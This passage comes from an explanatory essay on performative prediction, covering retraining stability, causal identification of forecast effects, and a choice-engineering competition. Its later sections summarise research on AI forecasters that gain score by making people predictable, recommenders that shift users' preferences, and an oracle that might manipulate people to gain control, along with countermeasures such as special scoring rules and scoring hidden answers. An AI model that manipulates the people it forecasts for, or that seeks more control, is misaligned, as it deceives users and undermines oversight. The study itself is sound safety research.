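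If the risk isn't convex, the engineer has to try models that are far apart. Jagadeesan and colleagues found in 2022 that she can skip some of these trials, because each deployment gives her the whole distribution of data, on which she can test any other model. She still doesn't know how far people would move in response to that other model. Suppose the clinic announces 0.6, sees 60 per cent attend, and knows that ε is at most 0.5. Under a forecast of 0, attendance would be at least 30 per cent and the error at least 0.30, so that forecast isn't worth trying. The same reasoning excludes every forecast up to 0.5. Under a forecast of 1, attendance could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent and the error anywhere from 0.60 to 0.20, so that forecast is worth trying. Knowing a limit on people's responsiveness therefore lets the engineer learn more from the records of a stable model, but she has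 to get that limit from another source.

### Beyond the limit

If ε is finite but above γ/β, a stable model still exists, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the models lie in a bounded range. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard even when ε is just above γ/β. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. If small changes in the model can make people's responses jump, there may be no stable model.

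One remedy is to retrain on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining can handle. With the contrary patients, for example, the clinic has announced 0.2 and then 0.8, and seen 80 per cent attend and then 20 per cent. If it gives both rounds equal weight, it announces 0.5, half the patients attend, and it never needs to change its forecast again. But equal weights can slow convergence. In the original clinic, three rounds of retraining from 0 reach 0.525 on the latest data but only about 0.41 on all data so far, because the early rounds hold the average down. The choice of weights therefore matters, since the paper also shows that methods using earlier data can converge faster than the best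 speed possible for ordinary retraining.

Farina and Perdomo showed that pooling all past data leads to a form of stability if the institution is willing to choose among its models at random. This holds however people respond, even if a small change in the model makes their behavior jump. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Their theorem applies to algorithms with no regret. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model she could pick with hindsight, on the same records. An algorithm has no regret if regret divided by the number of rounds, T, shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever records arrive. An equal mixture of all the models that such an algorithm has deployed is stable to within Regret/T on average.

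As in Perdomo's game against Nature, the guarantee holds against an opponent who moves second, so it also covers real people. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each record, is a no-regret method even if the loss is only convex.

The school's impossible students graduate at a rate of 85 per cent with a tutor and 65 per cent without. If the school retrains on the latest cohort only, its forecast alternates between 0.65 and 0.85. If it retrains on all cohorts so far, starting from 0.65, its next forecasts are 0.85, 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.71, and they approach 0.7. The forecast falls below the cutoff for about one cohort in four, and those cohorts get tutors. The proportion is the same as in the lottery that made the school's forecasts calibrated, but here the school reaches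 it without knowing how tutoring affects anyone.

A stable mixture can still be a poor one. The coin-tossing forecaster is very nearly stable in this sense, yet its error was twenty-five times larger than necessary.

Finding one may also take many deployments, which for a large platform can be more limited than data. Farina and Perdomo imagine a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their later paper gives a method that gets within δ of stability in roughly d log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Tightening δ from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the number of deployments by about half, whereas the earlier method could need ten or a hundred times as many. They also prove that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the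 models in the mixture is itself a stable model, even at exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate forever.

### Several forecasters at once

If a bank tightens its lending rules, the applicants it turns away go to other banks, so those banks' data change even though their models haven't. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) use this example in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* to extend the two kinds of solution to competing forecasters. In a stable equilibrium, each bank's model is the best one for the data that all the banks have jointly produced. In a Nash equilibrium, each bank has the lowest performative risk it can get while the others keep their models, taking into account its own influence on applicants.

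Whether joint retraining reaches a stable equilibrium depends on which firms influence which others. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) represent this influence as a matrix Γ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how far firm i's best model moves when firm j changes its model by one unit. With a single firm, Γ is a number that takes the place of εβ/γ. With several firms, retraining converges if the spectral radius of Γ, the factor by which each round of influence eventually multiplies a disturbance, is below 1.

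In an invented example with two banks, each bank's own influence gives it a factor of 0.6, so either would settle down if it were alone. But if each also moves the other's best model by 0.5, the spectral radius is 1.1, and a small disturbance can grow by a tenth every round. This growth requires influence in both directions. If one bank strongly affects the other but isn't affected in return, the radius stays at 0.6.

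Earlier work reduced these effects to one total, so its test could fail even when retraining converges. Consider a hundred firms in a ring, each of which affects only the next, with strength 0.5. The test that Narang and colleagues proposed in 2023 gives 5, above the limit of 1, but the spectral radius is 0.5 and retraining converges. For spectral radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which any firm that relies on its own local information accumulates losses at a steady rate, whatever its retraining rule. Their proof covers a limited number of rounds, and that number grows as the radius approaches 1. They also cite a 2023 result by Piliouras and Yu that forecasters who update too aggressively produce chaotic movements. The theorem about stable mixtures extends to several forecasters too, again without any condition on how people respond.

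All of these results apply to retraining on exact data, or on enough data for the errors to average out. A bank with a finite sample must also account for errors from earlier rounds, because each model it fitted helped produce the data for the next. Zhang and colleagues work out how these errors accumulate, which lets a bank put a confidence interval around the model it has reached.

### When the model is only part of the cause

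A bus strike can empty a clinic's waiting room whatever the clinic has forecast. Lee and Zrnic allow for such causes by splitting the data at time t into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here αₜ is the share of the data that the model doesn't affect, and Pₜ is the distribution of the unaffected data, which may change from one round to the next. This setting is called partially performative prediction.

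The unaffected share makes retraining steadier because it multiplies the factor εβ/γ by 1 − αₜ. When half the clinic's patients ignore its forecast, each round of retraining removes three quarters of the distance to the stable forecast of 0.4, instead of half. But the stable forecast can now move. If a bus strike cuts attendance among the patients who ignore the forecast from 0.3 to 0.1, the stable forecast drops to about 0.27, and the clinic has to retrain toward the new value. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from lagging behind the stable model grows at most in proportion to the total distance that model moves.

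In a simulation based on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some customers adjusted their features to get a better score. When the unaffected part of the data stayed the same from round to round, retraining did best if that part was large. When it was redrawn at random every round, retraining did best if that part shrank quickly. Retraining therefore copes better with customers' regular responses to it than with unpredictable changes that have other causes. But it doesn't distinguish between the two. If attendance at a clinic falls after the clinic changes its forecast, it will retrain in the same way whether the forecast or a problem with the buses caused the fall.

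## Learning how people would respond to a forecast not yet made

Unlike Molina's God, the clinic doesn't know how patients would respond to a forecast it has never made. To find its performatively optimal forecast, it has to experiment or make assumptions about its patients, and it usually has to do both.

Having made many different forecasts in the past doesn't always help. Suppose that patients differ, and that the clinic looks up the share x of past appointments each patient has kept and announces that share as its forecast, so p = x. Suppose also that its records show patients attending with probability 0.2 + 0.6x (the numbers are invented). The records then contain forecasts all the way from 0 to 1, but they fit each of these rules equally well:

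- 0.2 + 0.6x, where the forecast has no effect
- 0.2 + 0.6p, where only the forecast matters
- 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.3p, where the patient's habits and the forecast matter equally

Suppose a patient who has kept half of her appointments is given a forecast of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Her chance of attending is 50 per cent under the first rule, 74 per cent under the second and 62 per cent under the third. More records of the same kind won't settle which rule is right, because x equals p in every one.

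*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* treats this as a problem of causal inference. The quantity the clinic wants is

M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(P = p)]

which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone sets their forecast P to p, whatever the model would have told them. M is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible M. The paper proves that M is not identifiable if the forecast affects the outcome and the deployed model f is a fixed function of the features. The proof is short. In M(x, p), replace p with f(x), the forecast that the model gives to such a person. The new function ignores the forecast entirely, yet it agrees with M on every record, because in every record p was f(x).

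An engineer who doesn't record forecasts is even worse off, because she can learn only how outcomes vary with features, and that relationship changes with each new model. The paper calculates the added error for a numerical outcome that rises by α for each unit of forecast. If she fits the relationship under one model and then deploys another, her average squared error grows by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts. A lender that changed its interest rates between collecting its data and testing its new model would see this added error but no obvious source for it.

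### Separating the forecast from the person

The obvious remedy is to randomize the forecast. If the clinic tosses a coin to decide whether patients with x = 0.5 are told 0.4 or 0.6, and the third rule is true, 47 per cent of the first group will attend and 53 per cent of the second. The two groups have the same habits, so the forecast accounts for the six-point difference, and the clinic learns that raising the forecast by 0.1 raises attendance by three percentage points. It learns this only for forecasts it had some chance of making. The paper's condition, which it calls output overlap, is that every forecast the new model might give a person must be one the old model might have given the same kind of person.

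Some systems already meet this condition. To protect privacy, an institution may add random noise to its predictions before releasing them, and if the noise can take any value, so can the forecast. But a bank that randomised its forecasts would in effect be assigning interest rates by lottery, which lending rules don't currently allow. Forecasts can also vary by chance without anyone intending it. If a college forecasts performance from an admissions test, two equally able students can get different scores, and therefore different forecasts. To learn from this variation, the college has to know how noisy the test is.

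There are two ways to do without randomness, and both replace it with an assumption. The first applies when the deployed model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcome. Suppose that the clinic had announced x² instead of x, and that attendance turned out to follow 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.3x². If the clinic is sure that habits affect attendance in a straight line, the curved part must come from the forecast. The paper proves a general version of this and argues that modern models, with their many parameters, will often be complicated enough. That seems optimistic, because engineers train a model to follow the outcome. If the direct link is curved, a good model will have much the same curve, and the clinic would mistake an effect of the patients' habits for an effect of its forecast.

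The second method works when there are only a few possible forecasts. Suppose the clinic tells patients they are "likely" to attend if x is at least 0.5 and "unlikely" otherwise. Patients just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same history. If 55 per cent of the first group attend and 45 per cent of the second, being told "likely" raises attendance by ten percentage points, at least for patients near the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The clinic has never told a patient with x = 0.9 that she is unlikely to attend, so to estimate the forecast's effect on her, it has to assume that the effect is the same for everybody.

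The paper tested this on American census records, with simulated responses to a model that predicted income. In the first test, the forecasting model was linear and had no randomness. A second model, trained on 200,000 records to predict the outcome from both the features and the forecast, attributed everything to the forecast. It fitted the old data well, but once a different forecasting model was in use, it did badly, worse than a model trained without the forecasts. So recording forecasts can make predictions worse if their effect can't be separated from that of the features. When the experimenters added even a little noise to the forecasts, added squared terms to the forecasting model, or rounded its output, the same method did about as well as one trained on data from the new model. But with only 5,000 records, the errors grew as the new model's forecasts moved further from the old ones,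 and the paper advises changing a deployed model gradually. Because the responses were simulated to fit the assumptions, the tests can't show whether real people's responses would fit them.

One of those assumptions, as in Perdomo's calibration theorem, is that nobody's outcome depends on the forecasts other people hear. When it fails, even a properly randomised trial can give the wrong answer about a full launch. For example, a side road that is fast when a navigation service sends one driver in a hundred down it will be jammed when the service sends everyone. The paper also assumes that forecasts don't change people's features, which rules out a borrower who changes her payment habits to get a better score from a credit model.

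### Assuming how people respond

For that borrower, researchers usually write down a theory of what she is trying to do. The field of strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better decision, and its standard assumption is best response, meaning that each person makes whatever change leaves her best off after counting what the change costs her. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, give a common version. A person who starts with features x₀ and faces a model θ moves to the x that maximises

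u(x) − ‖x − x₀‖²/(2β)

where u is what she gains from the model's treatment of her, and the second term is the cost of moving. If u is simply her score, θ·x, then the best x is

x = x₀ + βθ

Everyone shifts each reported feature by β times the weight the model gives it. If the model weights savings at 2 and length of employment at 1, and β is 0.1, reported savings go up by 0.2 and reported employment by 0.1 (in the lender's units). Repayment doesn't change, because in this version people change only how they look to the lender. The distribution map D(θ) then depends only on the original population, which the lender has on file, and on one unknown number, β.

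A different version fits loans with a cutoff. Each applicant can raise her score by at most β. Those within β below the cutoff move exactly to it, and the rest stay where they are, because a smaller improvement would get them nothing. The lender can then estimate β by counting the applicants at the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 620 and 8 per cent of applicants now score almost exactly 620. If 8 per cent used to score between 605 and 620, then β is about 15 points.

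Lin and Zrnic also describe a family of rules for self-fulfilling forecasts. Under these rules, the predicted outcome happens with probability β, and the outcome that would have happened anyway happens with probability 1 − β. The original clinic's rule, 0.3 + 0.5p, has this form if β is 0.5 and 60 per cent of patients would attend without hearing a forecast.

Each of these theories lets an engineer calculate how people would respond to a model that nobody has deployed, but only by ruling out most of the ways people might actually behave. The cutoff theory excludes applicants who give up when they see how far they are from the cutoff, and those who overshoot it because they don't know where it is.

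### Fitting the theory and optimising against it

Lin and Zrnic turned this practice into a general procedure called plug-in performative optimisation. The engineer starts with a family of possible distribution maps (a "distribution atlas"), with one map, D_β, for each value of β. She then does the following.

1. She deploys a range of models θ₁, …, θₙ, chosen at random, and records an observation zᵢ from the data that each one produces.
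2. She finds the value β̂ for which the family fits these pairs of models and observations best.
3. She calculates which model would have the lowest performative risk if D_β̂ were the true map, and deploys that one.

The third step needs computing time but no more people. In the clinic, the engineer would announce various forecasts and fit a straight line to the attendance figures. This would give 0.3 + 0.5p, and the engineer would then announce 1, the best forecast under that rule.

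How much can she lose by trusting the fitted map? Write β* for the value that β̂ would approach with unlimited data, and PR^β(θ) for the risk of θ calculated from the map D_β. Two errors matter:

MisspecErr = the largest gap, over all θ, between PR^β*(θ) and PR(θ)

StatErr = the largest gap, over all θ, between PR^β̂(θ) and PR^β*(θ)

The first is misspecification, the error that remains because no map in the family is the true one. The second comes from having a limited number of observations. Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's true risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

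2(MisspecErr + StatErr)

Let e be the sum of the two errors, so that a risk calculated from the fitted map is wrong by at most e. The true optimum can then look worse than it is by at most e, and the chosen model better than it is by at most e. Since the engineer chose the model that looked best, its true risk is at most 2e above the optimum's.

More data shrink the statistical error, StatErr, but not the misspecification error. Under fairly mild conditions, StatErr falls like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes roughly four times as many observations. Methods that assume no theory of behaviour avoid misspecification, but they have to search among the models themselves. Lin and Zrnic compare their procedure with the method of Jagadeesan and colleagues, whose error bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters. Halving that bound takes about 64 times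 as many observations with five parameters and about 2,000 times as many with ten. A slightly wrong theory of behaviour can therefore work better than none at any sample size the engineer is likely to have.

One of their examples shows that a wrong theory sometimes matters little. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, but the forecaster wrongly assumes the relationship is linear, 0.5 + βθ. If she tries forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, her fitted slope approaches μ + 0.75η. If μ and η are both 0.1 (values chosen for illustration), that slope is 0.175, and she announces 0.635. The true optimum is 0.634, and the difference in error is less than a millionth, although the theorem allows a difference of up to 0.05.

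The guarantee can also be too weak to be much use. Suppose the theory describes most people correctly but 5 per cent behave arbitrarily. For losses between 0 and 1, Lin and Zrnic's bound for this case allows an excess risk of 0.2, about as large as the clinic's entire error, however much data there is.

In the simulations, 5,000 invented people altered their features to raise their scores. When the engineer's theory had the right formula for the effort this took, the plug-in method quickly found a nearly optimal model. When the true effort rose more steeply with the size of the change than in the theory, the method still settled quickly, but on a somewhat worse model. Ordinary retraining also settled on a suboptimal model, and a search that used no theory improved slowly throughout.

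The first step is harder in practice than it looks, because not every forecaster can run many trials. A clinic can tell each patient a different number, so a thousand patients give it a thousand trials. But a lender whose applicants respond to its published rule can't publish a thousand rules, so it may have to infer how applicants would respond from the few it has used.

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues worked out how precise the plug-in answer is. They extended the method to several competing forecasters and improved the second step with a technique that uses cheap machine-learning predictions to reduce the noise in the estimate of β. For a large sample of size N they proved that

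√N(θ̂ − θ*) → Normal(0, Σ)

where θ̂ is the model the engineer ends up with and θ* is the one she would choose if she knew β* exactly. She can use this to put a confidence interval around θ̂, and under their conditions no other regular method of estimation gives a smaller Σ in large samples. But the interval is centred on θ*, which is the best model according to the best-fitting theory. If the theory is wrong, the true optimum θ_PO may be somewhere else, and with more data the interval closes in on θ* all the same.

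### A fitted rule that fails

Suppose the clinic announces forecasts drawn uniformly at random between 0.5 and 0.7, and records who attends. For a forecast p in that range, the attendance rate is 0.3 + 0.5p, as before. The engineer fits a straight line, finds these numbers, and calculates that a forecast of 1 will bring in 80 per cent of patients and have a squared error of 0.20.

But patients distrust extreme forecasts. When the clinic says they are certain to attend, they decide it isn't talking about them, and only 40 per cent turn up. The error is 0.60, three times what she expected and 2.5 times the 0.24 she had when she announced 0.6.

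She could not have seen the problem in her data. The forecasts were random, so she could separate their effect from the patients' habits, and the line fitted perfectly. With 100,000 patients, her 95 per cent confidence interval for attendance at a forecast of 1 would have run from about 78 to 82 per cent. That interval allows for chance in the sample but is valid only if the relationship is a straight line.

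If attendance follows the rule up to 0.7 and then falls steadily to 40 per cent at 1, the best forecast is 0.7, which was at the edge of the range she had already tried, and its error is 0.23. Changing the forecast gradually would have protected her. At 0.75 her line predicts attendance of 67.5 per cent, but the true figure is about 61 per cent, and a thousand patients would be enough for her to detect the difference.

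Small steps also have a drawback. Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster would have done best by announcing 0 or 1, but small steps away from a half would have reduced her error only slowly. Whether to jump depends on how people would respond to forecasts far from any yet tried, which the data don't cover. An engineer who jumps relies on her theory of behaviour, and that theory needs support beyond its fit to the existing data.

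### The Choice Engineering Competition

One kind of support comes from using theories to steer real people and seeing which works best. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to do this in a competition. The designers influenced people through the timing of small rewards, whereas the clinic used forecasts, but both had to work out how people would respond to something they hadn't yet encountered.

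Each participant chose 100 times between two options and tried to collect as many rewards as possible. After each choice they learned whether it had earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have. The designer of a reward schedule wanted them to pick one option, the target, as often as possible, but could not give it more rewards than the other, because each option had to carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. In the static track, designers fixed the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. In the dynamic track, a program could place the next reward after seeing the participant's choices so far.

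Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of influencing people's choices. Choice architects use qualitative principles. For example, because first impressions count, they might put the target option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. Choice engineers start with a quantitative model of how people learn and use a computer to search for the reward schedule that would most shift the model's choices toward the target.

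Before involving people, they tried both on a simulated learner that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which the learner keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and tends to choose the higher. The results show what misspecification costs:

| How the schedule was designed | Share of choices for the target, static | Share, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for Q-learning, the correct model | 64% | 70% |
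| First-impressions rule | 55% | – |
| Optimised for CATIE, a different model | 53% | 52% |

A learner with no preference would choose the target half the time. The schedule built on the wrong model did only slightly better than that and worse than the rule of thumb.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person faced one schedule, and the organisers assigned more participants to the better schedules as the test went on. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule for people was based on CATIE, the model that had been wrong for the simulated learner. CATIE combines several tendencies, including following trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. The CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. The organisers'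 own article, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method.

That can be true only of the static track, because the program with the highest score in either track had no quantitative model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that this program, their dynamic entry RaCaS, led 262 participants to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. Two slightly different versions scored 70.4 and 69.2 per cent.

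RaCaS relies on people's liking for patterns. At first every second choice of the target is rewarded, later every third, then every fourth and every fifth, so a participant who stays with the target keeps discovering a new rule. If she tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when she commits to the target again. The program places the other option's compulsory rewards on trials where it predicts she will choose the target, and leaves any remaining ones until the end. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers recalls that the idea came from watching colleagues who, while trying out earlier schedules, kept saying they had worked out the logic.

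Even in the static track, the win for quantitative models may have been narrow. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best static schedule, also designed by intuition, reached roughly 64 per cent and did not differ significantly from the winner. This is hard to reconcile with the university's announcement, unless the announcement compares whole groups of entries. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Ori Plonsky, who designed CATIE with Ido Erev, also co-wrote the organisers' article.

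RaCaS's higher score also doesn't show that intuition beats modelling, because a dynamic program can adjust to what each participant does, so its designer needs to know less in advance. The simulated learner was also easier to influence with a dynamic program, provided that the model was right. The static track is closer to the clinic's problem because its designers had to commit to a schedule before seeing any response to it, although they could learn from the choices of 400 earlier participants under other schedules.

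The results suggest that a designer can steer people quite strongly with only a rough idea of what attracts them, without an accurate model of each choice. They also show how steering can deprive people of the evidence they would need to notice it. Participants under RaCaS rarely tried the other option, and when they did they often found nothing, so it looked worse than it was. They earned about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices more evenly earned about 28.

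It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to ordinary life. Participants earned a fee of 40 cents plus one cent per reward. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many published "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, which found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish successes, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. They suggest that better tuning could make the RaCaS effect larger still. That may be true in this task, but elsewhere people have other sources of information and can share what they learn. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants liked the predictability, the feeling of control, or simply the lower risk, and these explanations would lead to different forecasts about a new setting. Nobody told the participants that a program was trying to influence them, or which option it favoured, so the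 results don't show what they would have done if they had known.

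## Why a forecaster scored on accuracy may gain by influencing people

The usual way to get an honest forecast is to pay the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, under which she does best by stating her true belief. Squared error is the simplest such rule. As in the clinic, a forecaster who announces p for an event that she thinks has probability q expects a loss of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't do anything about the second term, so her best choice is to make the first one zero by announcing p = q.

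This argument assumes that the forecast does not change q. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) cite a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy states the assumption that neither the forecaster nor her client can influence the event. If her announcement does change q, she can also reduce the second term by making people more predictable, which is why announcing 1 scores better than the honest 0.6 in the clinic.

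### Why the honest forecast is rarely the best one

Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Write G(q) for the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is q, with higher scores being better. For squared error, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is lowest at a half and rises towards 0 and 1. Every strictly proper rule has a G that curves upwards throughout, and its expected score for announcing p when the truth is q is

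S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

When the forecaster announces p, her expected score is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. The tangent lies below the curve except where it touches it, so for any fixed q she should announce q. But because G curves upward, it can't be level everywhere. Her best expected score is therefore higher at some values of q than at others, and if she can move q, she can gain by moving it towards those values.

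Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how far this takes her from the truth. They assume that she knows the response function R and that her client doesn't. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, so that it matches what she believes will happen once she has announced it. If she raises p slightly, her expected score changes at the rate

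G″(p)(R(p) − p) + R′(p)G′(p)

The first term rewards accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second is what she gains by changing people's behaviour. At the clinic's fixed point of 0.6, R′ is 0.5 and G′ is 0.2, so the second term is 0.1 and she gains by raising her forecast. An honest forecast between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if the second term is also zero there. With two outcomes, this means that either small changes in the forecast have no effect at that point (R′ = 0) or G is flat there (G′ = 0), which for squared error happens only at 0.5. The paper proves that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. Even when the second term is zero, the honest forecast may not be the best one. The more responsive clinic, where patients attend with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, has its fixed point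 at 0.5, and the honest forecast there was the worst one.

Under squared error, a best forecast that lies between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½)

If the forecast is self-fulfilling, R′ is positive and the forecaster moves her forecast further from a half. If it is self-defeating, she moves it closer to a half. As an invented example, suppose a road jams with probability 0.9 − 0.2p when the forecast chance of a jam is p. The correct forecast is 0.75, but the best-scoring one is about 0.71. With the lower forecast, fewer drivers avoid the road and the chance of a jam rises to about 0.76, which makes jams slightly easier to predict.

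With two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth under squared error is at most half the steepest slope of R. For the clinic, this limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear response functions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Nobody knows how well such functions represent real people's responses, but the simulation shows that sizeable errors can occur without a specially built example.

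### Changing the score

Some scoring rules tempt the forecaster less than others. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, so the clinic's forecaster would announce about 0.82 instead of 1, and 71 per cent of patients would attend.

When there are only two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the slope of R can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential scoring rules. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G″ is K times as large as G′, so the reward for accuracy outweighs the gain from influence, and the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability shrinks to R′/K. With K = 50, the clinic's forecaster would announce 0.62 and 61 per cent would attend.

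The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 50, a small misstatement lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is a half. An AI system trained on such a score might learn little about probabilities near a half, and a human expert would need to have millions of dollars at stake in one case and cents in the other. The paper proves that every rule that keeps the forecaster's error within a permitted limit has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the limit shrinks.

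With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the clinic forecasts whether a patient will be on time, late or absent. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down a line, but with three it can also move sideways, between forecasts that would score the same if they were honest. If a sideways misstatement makes patients more predictable, a steeper rule raises the penalty for the misstatement and the reward for predictability in the same proportion. The smallest error a designer can guarantee therefore grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence, while that influence is small.

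These results apply to rules that compare each forecast with a single outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. The clinic, for example, could take two patients who hear the same forecast p, and charge the forecaster

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ record whether each attended. If the patients act independently, the average charge is (p − q)², and the term that rewarded predictability is gone. A forecaster who announces 0.6 expects to pay nothing, and one who announces 1 expects to pay 0.04. This seems a good solution for a clinic with thousands of similar patients. It is no use for an election, which happens only once.

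### Treating people's responses as given

A designer can also keep an ordinary score and change how the system arrives at its forecast. Retraining does not count the gain from influence, because the engineer compares candidates only on outcomes already recorded. With a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable under retraining exactly when it is a fixed point. The same is true of a program that adjusts its forecast slightly after each outcome, provided the adjustment treats the outcome as given. In the clinic, a program with the same score and the same patients that instead tries various forecasts and keeps the one that scores best would end up announcing 1.

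Stability doesn't determine which fixed point the system reaches when there are several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the chance of a run is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but under squared error the best forecast is 1. A run then becomes 95 per cent likely, and the expected error is only 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. The exponential rule would lead the system to a forecast near 0.9, and its mirror image to one near 0.1, so a designer who used either would be choosing whether a run was likely. With repeated correction, the result depends on where the system starts. Its forecasts settle at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. According to the paper, this is safer than letting the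 system choose a fixed point to improve its score. That is probably right, but if the newspaper's first forecast happened to be 0.65, depositors would still end up facing a 90 per cent chance of a bank run.

### Influence that nobody planned

So far the forecaster has known how people respond and used that knowledge. But a training process can also produce influential forecasts when nothing in the system represents their effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in some of the earliest experiments on the subject. In the paper's terms, an incentive to influence is present if influence would improve performance. It is hidden if the training method would not lead a program to act on it, even with unlimited data.

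In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. This false prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces error later. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make it, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error.

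The results changed when the experimenters added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy whose second prediction happened to be above 0.5 had an easier task in the next round and scored well, so the method was more likely to duplicate it. With large populations and frequent selection, the programs often ended up making the false prediction. The experimenters had not changed the loss, and each copy was still learning only from its current error.

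Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option, sometimes failed a related test even without selection among copies. The program played a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by one point in the next round. It was set to ignore future rewards, so it should have stopped cooperating. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore attributed to the present move a reward that came from the previous one.

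Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each copy to a different simulated environment, so that another copy would benefit from its influence. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but failed in the news service.

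Later tests have also used simulated people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated users made more predictable choices under some preferences than others, so a recommender could gain by changing what they liked. The experimenters built the opportunity for influence into each simulation, so these tests can show which training methods exploit it but not how often it arises in real services.

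*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes another way a forecaster could come to influence people, which none of these tests covers. A model trained only on historical data cannot influence outcomes during training. If it still learns to choose forecasts for their expected score, it may start choosing influential ones once it is in use and can detect that people are reacting.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

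Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, were worried about an AI system that can only answer questions but might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. They proposed to hide a small, random share of its answers from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answers, while the answers that people do read earn nothing. The reward is

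I × S(F, o)

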